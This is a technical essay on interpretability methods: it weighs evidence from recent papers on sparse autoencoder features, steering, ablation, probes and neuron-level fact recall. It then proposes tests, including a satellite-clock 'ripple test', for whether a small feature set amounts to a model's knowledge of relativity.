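Sometimes steering works along a direction that the model uses, but the dictionary's reading of that direction fails. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found this in a small artificial model with eight dimensions for 32 known input features. The model represents 22 of these features and loses the other ten. Bal trained sparse autoencoders on the model's activations and picked the closest dictionary direction for each known feature.

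The better dictionary had a close match for all 22 features, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. But two of the matches were never active when their feature was present, although their similarity was above 0.999. The model had stored these features in pairs that point in opposite directions, an efficient arrangement for features that rarely occur together. The dictionary learned only one direction for each pair, and because a dictionary feature's activation can't be negative, it was active for only one member of the pair.

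In five such pairs across two dictionaries, ablating the dictionary feature had exactly zero effect on the silent member, because there was nothing to remove. Pushing the activation along the same direction with a negative sign raised that member's output by 143 to 310 times the average change in other outputs.

Someone who tested only steering would conclude that the dictionary feature represents the silent member and might then use it to detect that member, but the detector would never flag anything. Bal therefore recommends testing a feature separately for each use and retesting it whenever anyone retrains the dictionary.

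The mechanism is convincing because Bal built the model and could check its weights, but the reported rates of inactive features are not reliable. According to the abstract, up to 77% of the features that passed the similarity test in a worse dictionary were inactive. That figure is 17 of 22 matches, but only one of the 17 is identified in the text as having passed. In a second run, 18 features passed and three of those were inactive. In the test on a real model, GPT-2 Small, only seven of 83 concepts passed even a much lower threshold of 0.5, and one of those seven was never active.

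### Why the size of an effect can mislead

A large effect doesn't show that a model relies on a direction, and a small one doesn't show that the direction is irrelevant. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain some of the variation by measuring a concept as the total probability P of the words that express it. For a small push along a direction, the change in P is approximately the product of three factors:

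- Capacity is how much the push changes the scores of possible next tokens in general.
- Responsiveness is how easily the concept's probability can change in this context, and it equals √(P(1 − P)).
- Alignment is the correlation between the changes in score and the concept's own words, and it can be negative.

Responsiveness is 0.5 when the concept's words have a total probability of 50%, and about 0.1 when they have a total probability of 1%. With the other factors equal, the same push would change the probability five times as much in the first case. A relativity direction may therefore be a good one even if it does nothing in an answer about gardening. The log ratio between two single-token answers avoids this problem because it depends only on the difference between their scores.

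They tested this on 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using directions derived from labelled text instead of dictionary features. Compared with cases where capacity, responsiveness and alignment were all high, low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. When alignment was low, the push could make the concept less likely. The direction that best promoted a concept also varied between contexts. A direction transferred from one context to another kept at most about 40% of the best local direction's alignment.

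The best direction for detecting a concept can thus differ from the best one for steering the model. Shafran and Geva trained classifiers to detect each concept but restricted them to directions with high capacity. The classifiers' median accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, while steering with their directions improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model. But the restriction selects for strong influence on the output, which a parasite feature would also have. It doesn't test whether the model uses the direction to compute its answer.

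### Backup pathways

The opposite mistake is to reject a feature because ablating it has no effect. In a hypothetical case, a relativity feature normally contributes the whole margin of 3, and a backup contributes 3 only when that feature is missing. Ablating the feature therefore leaves the margin at 3.

Ablating both the feature and the other component lowers the margin to 0, whether the other component is a backup or both always work and either is enough. To tell these cases apart, one can ablate the feature while holding the other component at its value from the normal run. The margin falls to 0 if the other component is a backup, because its value in that run was zero, and stays at 3 if it was already doing the job. A fall to 0 therefore shows that the answer normally came through the feature, which an ordinary ablation would have hidden.

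Sutter and colleagues cite McGrath and colleagues (2023) and Rushing and Nanda (2024) as evidence that language models compensate for ablated components. They acknowledge that this weakens their ablation result, because another component could have taken over when they removed the plane. But such compensation can't explain why the same method could also make the carry add any number from 1 to 9.

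### Can causal abstraction still explain anything?

In a reply to Makelov and colleagues, Wu and colleagues (2024) argued that a patch isn't wrong merely because part of it lies in directions that later layers ignore. The invented network supports their argument. Its activations naturally vary along (1, 1, 0)/√2, and half of that direction's squared length is in the ignored second coordinate. Patching along it gives activations of (−1, −1, 0) and an output of −1, the same as when x is −1. The mixed direction is misleading because it connects the ignored coordinate to one that is normally inactive.

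Sutter and colleagues accept that an ignored part is not always a fault. They think the fault is combining two causally unrelated directions, but they have no general definition of "causally unrelated" for a neural network. They believe two directions should generally qualify if they concern unrelated properties of the data, such as gender and number, and if moving along one doesn't affect how the other changes the output.

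Geiger and colleagues defend causal abstraction with the explicit condition that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a suitable class of translations. Sutter and others had shown that any network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, so without this condition a match would be no evidence that the network implements the algorithm. But the parasite features show that allowing only linear translations is still too permissive, and that even allowing only rotations can be.

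Geiger and colleagues also discuss three criteria for saying that part of a system represents something: the part must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent the thing. Their account suggests that a part meets the first two criteria if it matches a variable in the algorithm. Parasite features are a counterexample, since they pass the matching test although the model doesn't use the information. The criteria still seem right, but they require a test of use that is separate from the patches that produced the match.

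The third criterion suggests one such test. When the model wrongly gives Newton's answer to a question that calls for Einstein's theory, a set that represents "which theory applies" may have the value it usually has for Newton. If the set often predicts such mistakes, no artificial route can explain that evidence, because nobody intervened in those runs. The evidence is still only a correlation. Mistakes with another cause, such as bad arithmetic, should leave the set at its value for Einstein.

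Geiger and colleagues think the choice of translations is best studied in connection with generalisation and prediction. But the new cases have to be different enough from the original ones, because Sutter and colleagues' parasites also worked on held-out prompts.

### Checks that help

No single check rules out every false route, but several expose the ones described here:

- Compare the edited activation with those in ordinary runs. In the invented network, the patch that gives (1, 0, −1) sets the third coordinate to a value it never has. A ban on every unfamiliar combination would be too strict, because it would also reject the correct patch, which gives (−1, 1, 0). The check can also miss parasites, since their steering direction may be active on other inputs.
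- Split the direction and patch the parts separately. If one part distinguishes the prompts, another changes the output, and neither works alone, the patch has probably connected them artificially. In a real model, the measure of capacity from Shafran and Geva could help to find the part that later layers respond to.
- Trace the path. Between Newton's prompt and Einstein's, the later components that carry the patch's effect should also change when nobody intervenes. Holding them at their original values during the patch should remove the effect.
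- Use several kinds of intervention. Patching, ablation and steering should give results that fit one explanation. If steering works but ablation doesn't, the cause could be a backup, a dictionary feature that is silent when it should be active, or a route that exists only during steering.
- Ask the same method for something absurd. For relativity, one could train the same kind of map to make the difference between Einstein and Newton control whether an unrelated review is positive. If that works as well as the real claim, the map is too flexible for its success to count as evidence.

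The last check matters most when someone has trained a direction or a map to produce the effect. For a set selected from a dictionary, the control with shuffled labels serves much the same purpose.

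## Whether a set that passes the checks amounts to knowledge of the concept

Suppose a relativity set passes every test so far. Ablating it makes the model worse at Einstein's half of new question pairs but not at nearby physics, and ablating matched random sets has little effect. A second dictionary leads to a set with the same effects, and nobody finds that the ablation works through an artificial route. These results are good evidence for claim C, that the model's computation about relativity normally runs through the set. Claim D, that the set is the model's knowledge of relativity, needs a further argument.

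One such argument compares the model with a student. We think a student knows relativity if she can answer varied questions about it, including new ones, because of something that would help her less with chemistry. The set plays a similar role in the model. The model uses the set, which matters more for relativity than for other topics and supports several kinds of inference, and the effect repeats. Anyone who denies that this is knowledge should be able to say what is missing.

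For a simple concept, Barez and colleagues accept a much shorter argument. Suppose a neuron is strongly active on the word "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and changing it shifts the output towards or away from concepts related to blue. They would conclude that the neuron corresponds to the concept of blue. But this standard requires no inferences, and the neuron only has to respond to a word. A neuron that responds to the word "relativity" and promotes "Einstein" and "spacetime" would meet it even if it played no part in answering questions about moving clocks.

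### Does the set respond to words or to physics?

The theory of relativity and its vocabulary nearly always occur together in text, so a critic can object that the set responds only to the vocabulary. Leaving out the theory's name doesn't fully answer this objection, because "moving clock" and "speed of light" are also typical of text about relativity.

Python keywords are again a convenient test case. Wilam (2026), in *CSP-Atlas*, measured how much of a model's response to a construct goes beyond its response to the keyword. The model has eight layers and was built so that most of its units are zero on any given input. The units here are the 2,048 coordinates of each MLP's output, not its hidden neurons. The method has four steps:

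1. Write prompts that combine each construct, such as a loop, with many built-in objects, such as "print" and "list".
2. Keep the units that are consistently active at the last token, whichever object the construct appears with.
3. Write prompts that contain the keyword without the construct, for example in a comment, a string or a variable name.
4. Discard the units that are also active on those prompts, and call the rest concept-only.

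The highest shares of concept-only units came from layer 5, when Wilam counted only the most strongly active units:

| Group | Concept-only units | All units kept in step 2 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 self-contained statements, such as "import" and "break" | 10 | 16 | 62.5% |
| 18 other constructs with a keyword, such as "for" and "if" | 32 | 55 | 58.2% |
| 34 built-in objects, such as "print" | 0 | 36 | 0% |

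The 62.5% is a peak and comes from only 16 units, fewer than three per statement. Average shares for syntax constructs ranged from 1.6% to 9.9%, depending on the settings. Wilam points out that the zero for built-in objects is partly due to the method, because step 2 keeps only what an object's uses have in common and removes its role in any particular one. The paper also reports 1,276 combinations of 43 constructs and 63 objects, but the full number is 2,709, so either many are missing or the description is wrong.

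The study is observational. Wilam didn't ablate the concept-only units and acknowledges that some may have no function. It's also unclear whether they represent the individual concepts. The units for the six self-contained statements resemble one another, although "import" and "break" do unrelated things. Many of these units may respond to the fact that each statement is complete in one line and needs no nested block of code. Similarly, relativity features that stay active without the name may respond to fast motion, or to the style of a physics exercise.

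The critic is right that a model can represent the word and the concept separately, but this also lets researchers use questions about unusual speeds to test which one a set responds to. If the set supports the right answer for a ship at 37% of the speed of light, it responds to a relation between quantities, which is hard to explain by familiar phrases alone.

A more radical critic would say that a model trained on text can only relate words to other words. Philosophers call this the grounding problem. It applies to everything a language model might know, so it doesn't count against this set in particular. It also seems less serious for relativity than for colours, because hardly anyone has perceived time dilation, and most people who know about it learned it from text and equations.

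### Can a small set hold a concept?

According to holism, a concept has its content because of its relations to other concepts. Someone who says "relativity" but sees no connection with light, speed or simultaneity doesn't have the concept. If holism is right, a dozen features could never contain the concept. Atomists think a concept can have its content independently of other concepts.

Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, asks which view of word meaning fits the way language models work, without assuming that models get meaning right. Models place words with similar meanings close together. He defends the view that a word's meaning depends only on its neighbours, not on its coordinates, so two spaces with different dimensions can represent the same meanings. This holistic view fits the earlier result that two dictionaries can divide the same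 content differently.

Sparse autoencoders suggest a rival picture, in which the meaning of "king" is a combination of features such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader". Grindrod uses an analogy to reject the argument that these features must be parts of the word's meaning because they add up to the activation. If we printed each English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten strips, some strips would be interchangeable and we could rebuild many words from them, but a strip would not be part of any word's meaning.

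The features' understandable labels are better evidence for the rival picture, but Grindrod finds that many of the features don't look like basic meanings. A random sample from Gemma 2 2B includes features for roofing materials, air conditioning and aviation regulations. For the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, a small model has four noticeably active features. The most active one responds to forms of "grow", and another responds to "-ing" endings.

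He also discusses a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If "coloured" is part of the meaning of "red", the rest of its meaning should be whatever separates red from other colours. But nothing could have that remainder without being coloured, so the "coloured" part is redundant. Similarly, if we take "physics" away from the concept of relativity, what remains (clocks that run slow, a constant speed of light) is still physics. Ablating a physics feature may make the model's answers worse, but we can't describe that as removing one part of the concept and leaving the rest. Grindrod leaves Fodor's problem open, and concludes that holism survives the discovery of features, provided the features are countable.

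The analogy with strips of paper counts against treating reconstruction as evidence, but it counts less against a selected set. Unlike the strips, the members of such a set alter the right answers in the right way when changed, which is why researchers chose them.

#### Boiling water and 100 °C

Holism also has experimental support. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked how a model might represent the link between boiling water and 100 °C. It could use a shared feature for great heat, or it could arrange water words and temperatures in similar patterns without any shared feature.

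Researchers computed a direction that steers Gemma 2 2B towards each of 18 water words, such as "icy" and "boiling", and each of 131 temperatures. The texts for the water words never gave a temperature in numbers, and the texts for the temperatures never mentioned water. The researchers call the difference between two directions a move. For example, the move from icy to boiling water corresponds to the move from 1 °C to 100 °C. If the move from icy to boiling resembles the move from cold to hot more than the move from cool to warm, do the corresponding temperature moves follow the same pattern?

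They compared all pairs among 49 moves. The rank correlation between the two patterns was 0.62 in the model's tenth layer, compared with an average of 0.31 when they shuffled the words. The shuffled average is above zero because two moves that share an end point resemble each other anyway. However, corresponding moves pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.07. In a sparse autoencoder for the same model, boiling water and 100 °C shared none of their 20 most active features. Cowley and colleagues found similar agreement for analogies, such as the one between arguments and warfare.

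Listing a concept's features can miss how the model relates it to other things. The model relates boiling water to 100 °C, but the leading features of the two don't show that relation. The relation between a slow clock and the lamps on the train might also be missing from their leading features.

However, a better match than the shuffled lists doesn't show that the model links boiling water with 100 °C in particular. Shuffling breaks the order from cold to hot along with the exact pairings, and two lists that both run from low to high might match fairly well whatever they measure. The agreement is also a correlation, so it doesn't show that the model uses these patterns when asked at what temperature water boils.

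A defender of the relativity set can accept holism and claim instead that the model knows relativity *by means of* the set. The relations can then be outside the set, in the weights that compute its values and in the weights of the later layers that use those values, while the set is a place where the model brings the relations together. This claim is also more accurate, since no set of features can answer a question by itself.

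Holism also means that a set can support more or less of a concept. A claim that a set amounts to knowledge of relativity should therefore list the inferences tested.

### Facts that involve many neurons

A different objection is that models don't store facts in small sets. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested this and two other common objections to studying individual neurons.

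Earlier studies mostly asked what activates a neuron. Shone and Dunlap instead looked at what it contributes to the output. A neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation, and they used a tool called the J-lens to read these vectors. They then switched neurons off or moved their outputs to other layers to test their interpretations. They report that:

- a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled;
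- a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers;
- making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact;
- models recalled facts through several paths that people can interpret.

One of their examples is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It adds "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output is the same in both cases and easy to understand, but someone who saw only the passages that activate it might call it polysemantic. Its automatic label, which describes when it activates, doesn't mention John.

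The 1% figure concerns two unrelated concepts *at once*, so it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have only one use. The John neuron, for example, has one output but contributes to at least two unrelated facts. Similarly, *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (2026) mapped a middle layer of Qwen3.8-27B and found that most neurons contribute to many topics, languages and typical contexts. In that map, it usually takes a set of neurons, rather than a single one, to distinguish one kind of content from another.

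Neurons shared between concepts affect the specificity test. If a relativity set includes a neuron that adds "slow", ablating that neuron may also change answers about tortoises, yet the neuron could still be part of how the model answers questions about relativity. A set of such shared neurons can be specific only as a combination, and ablating every member completely may make the set look less specific than it is.

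If recall usually runs through several paths, as the third finding suggests, removing one small set of neurons will often leave the answer unchanged. A relativity set that passes the ablation test either covers most of the paths or lies where they meet. In both cases, the involvement of many neurons doesn't refute the claim about the set. Another path that gave the same answers without the set would refute it, but then the set would have failed the ablation test.

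Some behaviours depend on very few neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) found six neurons, spread over six layers, that a model uses to predict the word "an". The study measures changes in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of next-word probabilities are identical. Ablating the six neurons gave a median of 4.99 on prompts that call for "an". Ablating all the MLP neurons in those layers except these six and another four that are always on gave 0.053, so the prediction hardly changed.

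Choosing "an" is a much narrower task than applying a theory. But the same paper cites work by Feucht and colleagues that traces base-10 addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer, and addition has unlimited applications. For relativity, the formula for how much a moving clock slows down could have a similarly compact mechanism, while the theory's history and vocabulary could be as widely distributed as other facts.

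Facts can be both distributed and readable. Shone and Dunlap's result supports the claim that the neurons behind a fact are mostly related to it, but not the claim that the model stores the fact in any one of those neurons or any small group of them.

### Representing something and saying it

All the relativity tests measure the model's answers, but a model can represent something that its answers don't show. For example, after a harassment report quotes a toxic message and continues with "The platform", the model may predict "removed". That word isn't toxic, but the model may well have represented the quotation as toxic.

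Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, developed a method for such cases called Concept-Targeted Attribution. They first trained a probe on the model's activations to score how strongly a concept is present for each prompt. They then traced which transcoder features contribute to that score, the same way others trace which features contribute to the next token. This gave two circuits for each prompt, one for the probe's score and one for the next token. They ablated the features found only in the first circuit, only in the second, or in both, and recorded the probe's score and how often the most likely next token changed.

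| Features removed | Toxicity, Gemma 2 2B | Truthfulness, Gemma 2 2B | Truthfulness, Llama 3.2 1B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | score 102.5 | score 41.9 | score 0.11 |
| Only in the concept circuit | 41.3, token changes in 0% | 29.8, token changes in 25% | 0.11, token changes in 0% |
| Only in the token circuit | 101.8, token changes in 100% | 41.8, token changes in 100% | 0.09, token changes in 100% |
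| In both circuits | 36.5, token changes in 38% | 2.9, token changes in 67% | 0.08, token changes in 17% |

The concept features and token features separate clearly for toxicity in Gemma. Removing the concept features more than halves the score and never changes the token, while removing the token features does the opposite. The separation is weaker for truthfulness in Gemma, where removing the concept features also changes the token on a quarter of the prompts. In Llama, removing the supposed concept features for truthfulness does not change the score. Palit and colleagues write that the effects are consistent across both models, which overstates the result for truthfulness in Llama.

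The experiment's design also makes it likely to find a separation between the two circuits. The score is a sum over the activations, so removing the features that contribute most to it is very likely to lower it. Likewise, removing the features that contribute most to a token is likely to change that token. The results show that the two circuits differ, but not that the model uses what the probe reads. In the clearest case, toxicity in Gemma, the concept features had no effect on the next token.

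For relativity, this means a set chosen for its effect on the margin between "slow" and "at the same rate" might only help the model produce Einstein's answer, not detect that relativity applies. A model could detect that and still give Newton's answer, for example because the question comes from a school exercise on classical mechanics. Researchers could check by varying whether the answer is a word, a number, an explanation or a line of code. If the set works for all of these, it isn't tied to one way of answering. They could also train a probe to classify a prompt's assumptions as Einstein's or Newton's, and see whether ablating the set lowers the probe's score. Features that affect both the probe and the answer are better candidates for knowledge than features that affect only one.

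The difference between knowing something and saying it also matters when researchers try to remove knowledge. In their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap examined models that other people had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Ablation changes a model differently from training, but it might also only hide knowledge. If the ablated model fails on the clock question, researchers should try other wordings, other languages and a few worked examples, because the model still has the knowledge if any of these brings the answer back.

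### The ripple test

These objections all imply that if the set holds the knowledge, altering it should change that knowledge and whatever the model infers from it, but nothing else. Researchers who edit facts in models call the changes in what the model infers ripple effects. For example, if someone edits a model so that it places a city in a different country, its answer about the city's currency should change too.

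For relativity, one could select the set using only the questions about clocks and the ship's hours, then patch in the values from Newton's prompts and test consequences not used in the selection, such as whether the lamps on the train flash at the same moment for a passenger. Patching is better than ablation here because one can predict the particular wrong answer it should cause on each question, and general damage would be unlikely to produce those answers every time.

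Satellite clocks are an especially good test, because motion slows them while weaker gravity speeds them up. In a circular orbit lower than about 3,200 km the effect of motion is larger, and above that height the effect of gravity is. Two questions therefore distinguish four possible results:

| Effects the model still applies | Clock on a satellite 1,000 km up, compared with the ground | Clock on a satellite 10,000 km up |
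| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | loses time | gains time |
| Only motion | loses time | loses time |
| Only gravity | gains time | gains time |
| Neither, as for Newton | keeps the same time | keeps the same time |

The unmodified model should give the answers in the first row. If the set covers the whole theory, the patched model should give those in the last row. A set found with questions about moving clocks may cover only special relativity, the part of the theory that deals with motion but not gravity. The patched model should then answer that both clocks gain time, even though no real satellite clock at the lower height does. That answer would be strong evidence for a claim about special relativity and against a claim about the whole theory.

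These heights are better than that of the GPS satellites, because many texts mention that GPS clocks gain about 38 microseconds a day. A model could have memorised that figure, and the patch might not change it even if the model draws all its other conclusions through the set.

Some answers about the same satellites should stay the same. Under either theory, a satellite 1,000 km up takes about 105 minutes to circle the Earth and needs the same solar panels. If the patch changes these answers too, it has affected how the model handles satellites or physics in general.

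Suppose the unmodified model correctly answers 100 questions about the consequences of relativity and 100 control questions. After the patch, 80 of the relativity answers change to Newton's answer, 5 change to something else and 15 stay the same, as do 97 of the control answers. The set then carries much of what the model uses to draw these consequences. If the 15 unchanged relativity answers are mostly familiar sentences such as "moving clocks run slow", the model has probably memorised them separately. If they are mostly about simultaneity, the set probably doesn't cover that part of the theory.

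People don't always draw the consequences of what they know. A student can understand time dilation and still get a question about satellites wrong. The test allows for this by including only consequences that the unmodified model draws correctly, so the model's general failures to do so don't count against the set.

The closest existing results are about places. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* suppressed the neurons for "Texas", which changed the capital the model named. Deng and colleagues used sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. They replaced one country's component with another's, which changed the model's answers about capitals, currencies and languages. These effects are all one step from the concept that was changed. A theory requires longer chains of consequences, including cases like the satellites, where two consequences have to be combined.

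A set could pass the whole ripple test and still be only a switch. It might select which theory later layers use, Einstein's or Newton's, while the weights of those layers contain everything that follows from each theory. Flipping the switch would change every consequence and leave everything else alone. Being a switch makes the set no less useful for predicting or controlling the model's answers, but it matters for whether the set counts as knowledge, because a switch contains almost none of the theory it selects. A direction that controls the answers without being part of the model's normal computation could also pass the ripple test, so the earlier checks on the route are still necessary.

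### The strongest wording for each result

A claim can be only as strong as the evidence for it. The last three rows of the table are about the hypothetical relativity set.

| Evidence | Strongest wording it permits |
| --- | --- |
| Wilam's units for Python constructs | In one small model, some units are active with a construct and inactive with its keyword alone. |
| The water words and temperatures of Cowley and colleagues | Related concepts can have similar arrangements without sharing their most active features. |
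| The facts traced by Shone and Dunlap | Recalling a fact usually involves many neurons, most of which represent something related to it. |
| The two circuits of Palit and colleagues | For some concepts, the features behind a probe's score differ from those behind the next token. |
| A relativity set that passes every test before the ripple test | The model's answers to these kinds of question about relativity depend on this set. |
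| The same set, if it also passes the ripple test | The model draws these consequences of relativity by means of this set. |
| The same set, if it also works for different kinds of output and the answers can't be recovered without it | The model's knowledge of relativity, as far as these questions test it, works through this set. |

Even the last row doesn't include the claim that the set *is* the knowledge. To justify that claim, researchers would have to show that the set does more than switch between theories whose content is elsewhere in the model. If the later weights turned out to contain what the theory implies, the natural candidate for the knowledge would be the set together with those weights, which would no longer be a small set of features.
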